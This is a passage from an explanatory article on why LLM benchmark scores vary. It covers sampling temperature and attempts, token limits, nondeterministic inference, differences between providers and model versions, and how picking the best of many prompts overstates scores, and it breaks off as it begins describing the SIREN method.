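$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which is the number of attempts that gives the model a 63% chance of solving it. After k attempts, one more attempt raises that chance by approximately

$$\frac{1}{H}e^{-k/H}$$

For a given k, this is largest when H equals k, because much easier questions are already solved and much harder ones will probably stay unsolved. With ten attempts, the questions that matter most are roughly those the model solves in 2% to 27% of single attempts. In the two-question example, a drop from 1 to 0.8 on question A lowers the score on that question by 20 points with one attempt and by almost nothing with ten. Ten attempts also raise the chance of solving question B from 10% to 65%.

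Orly and colleagues found very little gain from spreading the attempts over several temperatures, which could help if different questions have different best temperatures. They calculated the best possible division of k attempts among all the temperatures they had tested. On LiveCodeBench, this mixture beat the best single temperature for that k by at most half a point. When they chose both strategies without using results from the question being scored, the mixture scored between 1 point worse and 1 point better than the single temperature. A mixture has a clearer advantage over a temperature that stays fixed for every k, about 10% for some numbers of attempts, but an evaluator can get most of this by choosing a single temperature for each k.

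A simplified case shows why mixing temperatures helps so little. Suppose two hard questions have different best temperatures, and the model solves each with a small probability P at its own best temperature and never at the other's. If an evaluator splits k attempts per question evenly between the two temperatures, each question gets k/2 useful attempts. If the evaluator instead makes all k attempts at a temperature in between, the model solves each question with probability Q per attempt. When P is small, k/2 attempts at P are about as likely to produce a correct answer as k attempts at P/2, so the in-between temperature gives a higher expected score whenever Q is more than half of P.

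Most questions have a fairly wide range of temperatures at which the model's chance of answering correctly is at least half its best. Harder questions have narrower ranges, and fewer of them share a common temperature. But even in the group of MATH-500 questions with the least overlap, a single temperature fell within the range for between a third and two-thirds of the questions, depending on the model. The overlap was smaller for the hardest programming problems.

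Spreading attempts evenly over every temperature is a poor way to mix temperatures. With 16 attempts on LiveCodeBench, Mistral 7B scored 41.9% with an even spread and 47.5% at the best single temperature. The even spread scored lower because some of its attempts were at temperatures as high as 2.0, where the model solves almost nothing.

### Reasoning effort and token limits

An evaluator can also spend more computation on a single attempt by letting the model reason for longer. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, found that this helps even when the task is to remember a fact. Their benchmark has 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910, and a model has to recall both versions without looking anything up. They tested 32 models with reasoning on, set to high effort where the model offered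 a choice, and compared the results with runs without reasoning. Even with reasoning, the best model, Kimi-K3, gave both versions for only 52.4% of the questions.

Some of the models don't allow users to switch reasoning off, so Pan and colleagues set those to low effort instead. They therefore compared high effort with low effort for some models, and reasoning with no reasoning for others. A smaller gain in the first group wouldn't mean that reasoning matters less to those models. "High" also isn't a standard amount of reasoning, since each developer decides what it means.

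The token limit, the maximum length of an answer, can also change the measured difference between two models. Alimaskina and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and a compressed version of it on GPQA Diamond with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. As the limit rose, the original model became more accurate, while the compressed model's answers grew much longer but hardly more accurate. At 32,000 tokens, the original scored 66.2% and the compressed version 42.9%. The gap was smaller at 4,000 tokens, so an evaluator who used only that limit would have underestimated how much compression reduces accuracy.

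More tokens don't help a model that fails to stop. The compressed models sometimes reached an answer and then kept checking or restating it until they hit the limit. Alimaskina and colleagues wrote a program that detects loops, which it counts as any run of 20 tokens that appears at least four times in the last 1,024. When it finds a loop, the program stops the model and takes its answer if it has given one. Otherwise the uncompressed model restarts the question. This raised the compressed Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. Part of that gain came from the uncompressed model, so 74.2% doesn't measure what the compressed model can do alone.

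A token limit can also be too short for a model to give any answer. Desai and colleagues used the 25-token limit from Stanford's HELM project for several benchmarks. That is enough when solved examples in the prompt show the model how to answer briefly, but without them, some models used up their tokens on an introduction. On one of these benchmarks, Llama-2-70B produced no answer that the scoring program could mark. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because the scores depended more on answer format than on ability.

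### Models with a fixed temperature

Desai and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for all 53 models, partly because OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models accept no other value. Using the same temperature for every model favors those that perform well at that setting.

Temperature can change the measured gap between two models. Across all 975 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT OSS 20B solved about 27% at temperature 0.1 and 32% at temperature 1, while Mistral 7B solved about 7% and 5%. So GPT OSS 20B was ahead by 20 points at the lower temperature and 26 at the higher one. If an evaluator had to run GPT OSS 20B at 1 and chose 0.1 for Mistral 7B, the lead would be 25 points. All three leads are valid, but a reader who saw two of them in different reports might think one of the models had changed.

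The same temperature also makes some models more random than others, depending on how far apart their token scores are to begin with. If one token scores far above the rest, the model will nearly always choose it at temperature 1 and often at 1.5 as well. This may be why Qwen3-8B's score hardly changed over a range of temperatures in which Mistral 7B lost most of its score.

Changing the temperature may affect the gaps between models' scores more than it affects their ranking. Didenko and colleagues tested eleven models at two temperatures and found that the models' order stayed largely the same. But their benchmark measures cultural values and has no right answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about tests of ability.

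With many attempts, fixing the temperature at 1 may lower a score only slightly. With 256 attempts on LiveCodeBench, GPT OSS 20B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B scored within 0.3 points of what they scored at their best temperature. Only the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored much lower, with 68.9% at temperature 1 and 76.3% at 0.7.

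## Why do scores differ between runs, providers and model versions?

An evaluator can repeat a test with the same prompt and temperature and still get a different score. The server may round its numbers differently, another company may be running the model, or the developer may have released a new version under the same name.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

On most commercial services, the same prompt can produce different text even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces the variation mainly to rounding.

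Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A model computes its token scores from very long sums. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits the sums differently for large and small batches. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so the same request can produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times.

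Thinking Machines multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time. It therefore rejects the common explanation that runs differ because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Changing the batch size did change the result.

These differences are tiny, so with greedy decoding they matter only when the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. But one changed token can change the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on the text so far. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences appeared later.

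At temperatures above 0, rounding shifts the probabilities that the software draws from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the shift matters for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly matters for tokens near 0 or 1. Short answers vary less because they contain fewer tokens that a shift could change.

Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The rewritten software is slower, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

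### How far scores move from run to run

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0. On some tasks, the best run scored 5 to 15 points higher than the worst. When they ran the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, its output was the same in every run, which fits Thinking Machines' explanation.

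The answers to individual questions varied more than the scores. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of them. It got 44 right every time and 88 right at least once, while its median score was 69%. Repeated attempts can therefore solve extra problems even at temperature 0. Atil and colleagues also report a gap of up to 70 points between best and worst possible performance. This is the difference between the share of questions a model got right at least once and the share it got right every time, and no two runs were that far apart.

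These models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), the newer GPT-5 was steadier, with a success rate close to 96% in each of three runs, though a score that high leaves little room for variation.

Small tests make the problem worse. AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 1/30 of the score, or 3.3 points. If a model answers question i correctly with probability q_i, and the draws are independent, the standard deviation of its score from one run to the next is

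$$SD = \sqrt{\frac{\text{E}_i[q_i(1-q_i)]}{n}}$$

This is largest when every q_i is 1/2. With 30 questions the maximum is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and with 500 questions it is 2.2 points.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each at temperature 0.8, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is well above the maximum standard deviation of 9.1, so it is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Their main results look more plausible. Over ten runs on the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, its standard deviation over three runs was 0.3 points.

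The difference between two single runs of that model on AIME has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or 6.8 points. If a developer trained the model a little further and ran each version once, a 7-point gain would be very weak evidence of progress. Something like this may have happened with Open-RS1, a further-trained version of the same model. Its developers had reported strong gains, but it averaged 28.9% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' ten runs, about the same as the original. Another version, DeepScaleR, kept a clear lead over the original, with 37.0%.

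Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters with different hardware, and one model's average AIME score varied by up to 8 points. Part of this variation is probably chance. If each average comes from ten runs, the highest and lowest of the five averages would typically be 4 or 5 points apart even on identical machines.

### The same weights from different companies

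Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and many companies rent out access to the same one. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b through different providers on the 2025 AIME, with 32 runs each and reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, published the median scores, and a few days later the updated ones:

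| Provider | First results | 20 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebras, Fireworks and four others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | – |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% |

A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's servers were running an old version of vLLM, a program for serving models, which ignored the reasoning-effort setting and used medium effort for every request. Customers who had asked for high effort were unknowingly testing medium effort. After Microsoft updated the program, Azure's median rose from 24 correct answers to 28.

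CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its 36.7%. Compression makes a model faster and cheaper to run but less exact. The French government's site for comparing chatbots, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some providers may serve compressed versions without saying so.

Milder compression can be hard to notice. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120b. The six that used a lower-precision version scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9 points lower on the 2025 AIME than the other 13, but a quick test in the style of MMLU showed no gap. An evaluator who checks a provider with easy knowledge questions could therefore miss the lower math scores. The exact sizes of the gaps are less certain, because the paper gives the widest gap on AIME as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, and even the best service scored only 51%,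 far below Artificial Analysis's 93.3%. *Token Arena* and Artificial Analysis must have used different settings, perhaps different reasoning effort.

How much text a model can handle also depends on the provider. Gao and colleagues found that the longest input at which each service stayed at least 90% accurate ranged from 90,000 to 130,000 tokens. This makes no difference on a test with short questions, but a model that has to find a fact in a very long document may fail with one provider and succeed with another.

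A wrong chat template can lower a score too. The server wraps each message in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A chat model learns from text with one set of markers, so the wrong set makes the input unfamiliar. When Hochlehnert and colleagues left the template out, accuracy fell, especially for models trained to follow instructions. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists templates, compression and software bugs among the causes of degraded service, and warns that average scores alone may not reveal them.

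### How GPT-4 seemed to forget prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They told each version to think step by step and asked it whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17077, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

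Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% without being able to recognize a prime. They added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 because those would have been too easy. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

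Let a be the share of primes that a model calls prime and b the share of composites that it calls prime. On a test with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}$$

If the March version answered "prime" 97.6% of the time regardless of the number, its accuracy on the balanced test would be (0.976 + 0.024)/2, or 50%. If the June version answered "prime" 2.4% of the time, again regardless of the number, its accuracy would also be 50%. The 95-point fall would disappear because neither version could distinguish primes from composites.

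Narayanan and Kapoor found the same weakness in the written reasoning. The March version's output listed the divisors to check and then stated that none of them worked, without doing the divisions. The June version mostly skipped the steps and gave a one-word answer, and its responses averaged 4 characters, compared with 821 in March. The instruction to think step by step had stopped working by June, but the March version had lacked the ability that the instruction seemed to bring out.

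The programming test had a different flaw. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems and sent the raw output to an online judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that the judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting code-block markers around its programs, and the judge couldn't run programs that contained them. This is the same kind of failure as Phi-4's unreadable JSON. In a later revision of the paper, the researchers removed the extra text and retested the programs, and the June version's pass rate rose sharply. The drop to 10% is therefore poor evidence about GPT-4's ability to program.

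On a third task, a set of visual puzzles, both models improved by about 2 points and gave the same output as before for about 90% of the puzzles.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that behavior had changed and that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from its first, very expensive round of training, which developers don't repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows mainly changes how it behaves. Their criticism of the prime test holds up well, but their general argument is now weaker because later training can greatly raise scores on hard problems. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3% on the 2024 AIME, and OpenThinker2, a version of it fine-tuned on the written reasoning of stronger models, scored 53.0%. It's debatable whether that training created an ability or brought out an existing one,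 but an evaluator shouldn't assume that two versions of a model have the same capabilities just because they share their first round of training.

### Does a good prompt work on another model?

Using the same prompt for every model version can make a comparison unfair, because a prompt that suits one version may not suit another. Several studies have optimized a prompt for one model and then tried it on others, and the gain usually shrinks.

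*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) did this with four models and scored the prompts on held-out items. These are the average gains over the plain prompt, in points:

| Task | Model's own prompt | Another model's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting exceptions (program errors) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 3.6 | 2.7 |
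| Predicting a program's input | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| All evaluations | 3.5 | 1.3 |

About a third of the benefit carried over on average, but almost none of it came from the last two tasks. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports a similar pattern for prompts optimized on DeepSeek-V3. These prompts usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but less, and in a few cases they did worse than the starting prompt.

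Moving a prompt from one model to another can lower accuracy. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved system prompts between models on 400 logic questions about whether one statement follows from another, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. Results were better on chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), where 31 of 49 transfers raised the average score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. A model's own prompt isn't always the best one for it, since one prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.

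The strongest evidence that prompts transfer between models comes from *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which shortened the solved examples in a prompt as far as possible while it still worked on one model, then tested the shortened prompt on five others. Most of the shortened prompts still worked, but one that worked on Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five. However, the study measured whether the output followed a set of constraints, which is easier to preserve than a gain in accuracy.

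A comparison with a fixed prompt therefore mixes two things. Let B(m) be model m's best score over the allowed prompts, and let L(m) be the number of points it loses by using the fixed prompt p instead. For an old version m₁ and a new version m₂,

$$S(m_2,p,s)-S(m_1,p,s) = [B(m_2)-B(m_1)]-[L(m_2)-L(m_1)]$$

The first bracket is the change in the best score, and the second is the change in how far the prompt's score falls below the best score. Suppose an evaluator keeps the prompt that worked best for the old version, which scored 70% with it. The new version scores 68% with that prompt and 75% with its best prompt. With the prompt held fixed, the score falls by 2 points, although the best score has risen by 5.

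Here L(m₁) is 0 and L(m₂) can't be negative, so the fixed prompt can make the new version look worse than it is but never better. If nobody has tuned the prompt for either version, the comparison can favor either one. For example, Dragon's persona gave GPT-4 a much larger lead over GPT-3.5 in the public Turing test than other prompts did.

A fixed prompt is still the right test for a company that will switch models and change nothing else, because its product can break if the new model adds code-block markers, just as it can if the new model is less capable. But it is a mistake to report the result as a change in what the model can do.

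### What a dated model name secures

Developers often sell access to specific versions of a model under dated or numbered names, as with the March and June versions of GPT-4. A dated name is meant to keep the customer on one version, while the plain name may switch to a newer one. Dated names would prevent the confusion over GPT-4 if the system behind each name never changed.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for unannounced changes in 189 services from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary between requests because of rounding, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

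They found 37 likely changes in 29 services. Of these, 34 involved open models, where the provider usually isn't the developer. The method doesn't show whether a provider changed the weights, the compression, the software, the hardware or a hidden system prompt. A change it detects may also be too small to affect a benchmark score. The method works only where a provider reveals token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a website that gives access to many providers, only 23% of the services did, so the three changes found in closed models are weak evidence of how often closed models change.

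Even if the weights stay the same, a dated model name doesn't fix the batch size or the default reasoning effort. With a closed model, outsiders also can't check whether the provider adds text to the prompt or sends some requests to a different model. Researchers can use a dated version only until the developer withdraws it. In 2023, OpenAI kept its dated versions available for a few months, and it had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and Bergen wanted to run longer Turing tests.

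Evaluators have more control over models with open weights, because they can download the weights and keep the exact file for as long as they like. If they also keep the same hardware and run software like Thinking Machines', a test at temperature 0 should give the same answers every time.

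## What happens to the best score as more prompts are tried?

When an evaluator tries several prompts on one model and reports the best score, that score tends to rise as more prompts are tried. Extra tries can turn up a better prompt, but they also make it more likely that an ordinary prompt will score well by chance. The highest score is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck, so it tends to overstate how well the model does with that prompt. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse.

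### Separating better prompts from luck

Suppose the true success rates of the available prompts follow a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and testing adds a normal error with standard deviation e to each one. The observed scores then also follow a normal curve around m, with variance s² + e². Let c_K be the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1), which is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The best of K observed scores is on average

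$$m + c_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

Part of the winner's distance above m comes from having a better prompt and part from a lucky error. For normal curves, the expected true rate of a prompt with observed score x is

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}(x-m)$$

Putting the expected best score in place of x gives the winner's expected true rate:

$$m + c_K\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

The winner's curse is the observed figure minus the true one, c_K e²/√(s² + e²). Hu and Tang (2026) derive the same result in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* and note that geneticists call it the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

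Suppose the true rates of the prompts have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The error e is about 4.6 points with 100 test items and 10.2 points with 20.

| Prompts tried | Items per prompt | Winner's observed score | Winner's true rate | True rate of the best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 35.2% | 33.9% | 34.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 44.2% | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 53.1% | 47.4% | 50.1% |
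| 2 | 20 | 37.3% | 32.8% | 34.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 50.0% | 37.6% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 20 | 62.6% | 42.3% | 50.1% |

With ten prompts and 100 test items, the top-scoring prompt scores about 44%, but its true score is about 41%. With 20 items, the top score rises to about 50%, while the true score of the prompt that earned it falls to about 38%. The best of the ten prompts has a true score of about 42% in both cases, but scores on the shorter test are noisier, so a worse prompt comes out on top more often.

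For the same total number of answers, short and long tests can be about equally good at finding a strong prompt. Testing 100 prompts on 20 items each takes 2,000 answers, and so does testing 20 prompts on 100 items each. The top-scoring prompt's true rate is about 42% in the first case and 43% in the second, but its reported score is 63% in the first and 47% in the second.

These formulas are approximations that become unrealistic for thousands of prompts, because a normal curve has no upper limit and a success rate does. They also treat each prompt's error as independent. If every prompt is tested on the same items, an easy set of items raises all the scores together without favoring any one prompt, so the winner's curse is smaller.

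Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated the extreme case, where s is zero and the whole rise is luck. Every simulated prompt had a true rate of about 59.6% and was scored on the same 500 items. The best observed score was 1.5 points too high with 3 prompts and 4.0 points too high with 50. The formula gives 1.9 and 4.9 if errors are independent. When two equally good systems were compared, one with 50 prompts and the other with 3, the one with 50 got the higher best score 94% of the time.

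### How much of the rise from 41% to 49.7% was luck?

In Jones and Bergen's public Turing test, the best score rose as they added prompts. The October 2023 version of the paper had 25 machine witnesses, and the best one, Sierra, passed as human in 41% of 79 games. The final version had 45 witnesses, and the best one, Dragon, passed in 49.7% of 855 games, while Sierra's pass rate was 39%.

The standard error is 5.5 points for Sierra's 41% and 1.7 points for Dragon's 49.7%. If we assume that the witnesses' true rates had a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula for a single observed score gives rough estimates of 37% for Sierra's true rate and 49% for Dragon's. Luck would then account for about 4 points of Sierra's rate and less than 1 point of Dragon's, and without it the rise from Sierra to Dragon would be about 12 points instead of 9.

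Luck contributed little to Dragon's rate because the software kept giving more games to whichever witness was ahead. A witness that led only by luck would probably have lost its lead as it played more games.

Adding 20 more prompts of similar quality would not normally raise the best rate this much. Going from 25 to 45 prompts raises c_K only from 1.97 to about 2.2, which adds 2 or 3 points if s is 10. But Jones and Bergen made Dragon by editing Sierra, and a prompt made this way probably starts from a higher mean than a new one would. Dragon was also tested with an improved set-up and mostly first-time judges, so the rise can't all be due to the prompt.

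The November prompt, the runner-up in October, had passed in 40% of 140 games, but its pass rate fell to 31% by 446 games. It must have passed in only about 27% of the 306 games in between. Under the same assumptions, luck explains only about 2 points of that fall. More experienced judges are a more likely cause, since only 18 of those 306 games were against first-time judges.

### Automated prompt search

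Software can now write and test prompts without a person reading transcripts. Hu and Tang studied two widely used programs that do this, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA starts with an instruction and runs it on a small batch of training items. A language model reads the failures and writes a new instruction, which GEPA tries on a small batch before testing it on a separate validation set. GEPA repeats this many times with the same validation set and returns the instruction that scored highest on it. MIPROv2 writes all its candidate instructions at the start, then tests some of them on the validation set and uses the results to choose which to test next.

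In Hu and Tang's experiments, the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions and Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions. They used TREC, which asks a model to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, Banking77, which asks it to sort bank customers' messages by topic, and GSM8K. They also scored each returned instruction on 600 held-out items. These are the average gains over the starting instruction, in points:

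| Search | Validation items | Gain on validation items | Gain on held-out items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5 | −1.6 |
| GEPA from a good instruction, TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA from a good instruction, TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a good instruction, Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
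| GEPA from a good instruction, Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

GEPA found a much better instruction for TREC, but with 16 validation items, its validation score showed twice the actual improvement. When it started from an instruction that was already good, there was little left to gain, but luck still produced an apparent gain of 25 points. These results show that users shouldn't quote the validation score that the program returns. They don't show that GEPA's published gains are inflated, because the paper reports accuracy on separate test sets.

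More validation items made GEPA's validation score more accurate but didn't make its instructions better. After 2,250 test answers on TREC, GEPA had tried 91 instructions with 16 validation items, for a held-out gain of 18.5 points, and 9 instructions with 256 items, for a gain of 19.0. As in the example with 2,000 answers, trying many instructions on short tests worked about as well as trying a few on long tests. MIPROv2 compared nearly the same candidates with either number of items, so shorter tests didn't widen its search. On TREC, its held-out gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16.

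The formula predicted how GEPA's overstatement would change with the number of validation items, but the largest overstatements were 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size. Hu and Tang attribute the difference to GEPA using the same validation items to choose which instructions to develop further, so its candidates aren't independent draws.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In a self-improvement loop, a model proposes changes to its own instructions and keeps a change if it scores better. Hu and Tang ran such loops with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model was given its current instruction and four of its failures, and it wrote four new versions of the instruction. The program tested all four on a selection set that stayed the same throughout the run, and replaced the current instruction if the best new version scored higher.

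After 20 rounds, the score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, depending on the task and model, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On Banking77, loops with 16 items appeared to gain 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy barely changed, falling by 0.6 points.

A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K it made no clear difference, because no loop gained more than about 3 points.

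After the first rewrite, which often helped because the starting instruction was a single sentence, the loops had few real improvements left to find. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out items, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, and the average later rewrite was worse.

When most prompt changes are harmful, keeping whatever scores better can overstate progress even if only one candidate is tested at a time. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. The rewrite will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain will average 2.6 points despite the true 5-point loss.

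Hu and Tang compared the formula's predictions, adjusted for this filter, with the actual overstatement for 72 changes that loops accepted in their first round. With 16 selection items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points and the prediction was 9.0. With 64 items, they were 3.2 and 3.8. The predictions were much less accurate within single settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0, though that comparison included only a few changes.

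The measured gains from later changes were inflated by less than the formula predicts, probably because the current instruction had already won by luck on the same items, so a rewrite had to beat an inflated score. As a result, a loop accepts fewer rewrites that only appear better, but it may also keep a lucky instruction over a slightly better one.

Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't fix the problem. Hu and Tang chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, loops using this rule ended 1.6 points below loops that kept any rewrite with a better score, a difference that could be due to chance. A standard significance test rejected so many good rewrites on TREC that the final gain was 7.4 points lower for the smaller model and 12.3 points lower for the larger one.

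### Scoring the winner on new items

The simplest correction is to choose the prompt on one set of items and score it on another. The luck that helped a prompt win doesn't carry over to new items, so the held-out score is right on average. In the example with ten prompts and 100 items, the winner's expected score falls from 44% on the tuning items to 41% on new ones. The held-out score still has a sampling error of about 5 points with 100 new items.

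Hu and Tang tried this on their loops by scoring the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items the loop had never used. This check took a tenth as many answers as the loop, and its estimates of the gain were not overstated on average. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains.

If no items are left over, an evaluator can estimate how much of the winner's score is luck and subtract it. The variance of the observed scores is about s² + e², so estimating e² from the answers to individual items and subtracting it from that variance gives an estimate of s². The formula for a single observed score then shrinks the winner's score towards the mean. In the example, the winner's lead over the mean shrinks from 14.2 points to 10.7.

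Across Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, a shrinkage correction removed most of the average overstatement, but the corrected gains for individual settings still had errors ranging from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage is therefore useful for summarizing many searches but unreliable for a single one.

### When the test items choose the winner

Held-out items no longer guard against an inflated score once someone uses them to choose among the final prompts. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, examined a common way this happens. They ran several prompt optimizers, each with its own tuning data, and compared the resulting prompts on a separate test set. Picking the best prompt from that comparison is another search, this time on the test items.

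The measure was accuracy on the worst-scoring group, which matters when, for example, a toxicity filter should work equally well for comments about different religions or races. Each group's accuracy is the average of its accuracies on toxic and harmless comments. The worst-group gain is the lowest group accuracy with the new prompt minus the lowest with the starting prompt.

To find out how large a gain luck alone would produce, Marchenko and Somov resampled the test items 4,000 times. In each resample, they calculated every prompt's gain over the starting prompt, subtracted the gain it had on the real test, and recorded the largest difference. The subtraction simulates the case where no prompt is better than the starting one.

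On CivilComments, a set of online comments about eight identity groups, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points. The best prompt would gain 2.7 points on average by luck alone, so there is no reason to think any of the 36 was an improvement. On MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points. The best gain from luck alone averaged 1.4 points and reached 3.8 in only 1.4% of resamples, so this gain is probably real.

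Luck affects a worst-group score more than it affects overall accuracy because each group contains only a fraction of the items. In all three of Marchenko and Somov's benchmarks, the expected gain from luck was about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test.

A worst-group gain can also understate how much a prompt helps the group that started worst. In a toxicity test in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst language at the start, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst language, so the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points.

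Even a gain that isn't luck may apply to only one model. On Gemma 3 12B, the model that the optimizers had used, four prompts significantly improved results for the group that had started out worst. Marchenko and Somov ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the four gains appeared on either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. Luck can't easily explain the losses, because a lucky gain should shrink towards zero on a new model, not become a loss. Testing the prompts on new items with Gemma wouldn't have revealed the problem.

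The winner's curse also affects model rankings. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, when it listed 173 models and the two leaders were tied at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, picked the top-scoring model, and measured how far its score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling this gap down to the full number of tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score was about 0.9 points too high.

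If all 173 models were equally good and their errors independent, luck would add about 5 points to the top score. The actual figure is 0.9 points, because most of the models are too far behind to win by luck and all of them attempt the same tasks. But 0.9 points is still more than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025.

### SIREN: splitting the test items many times

A single split into tuning and test items wastes some of the data, and the result depends on which items land in which part. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN that repeats the split. It works as follows:

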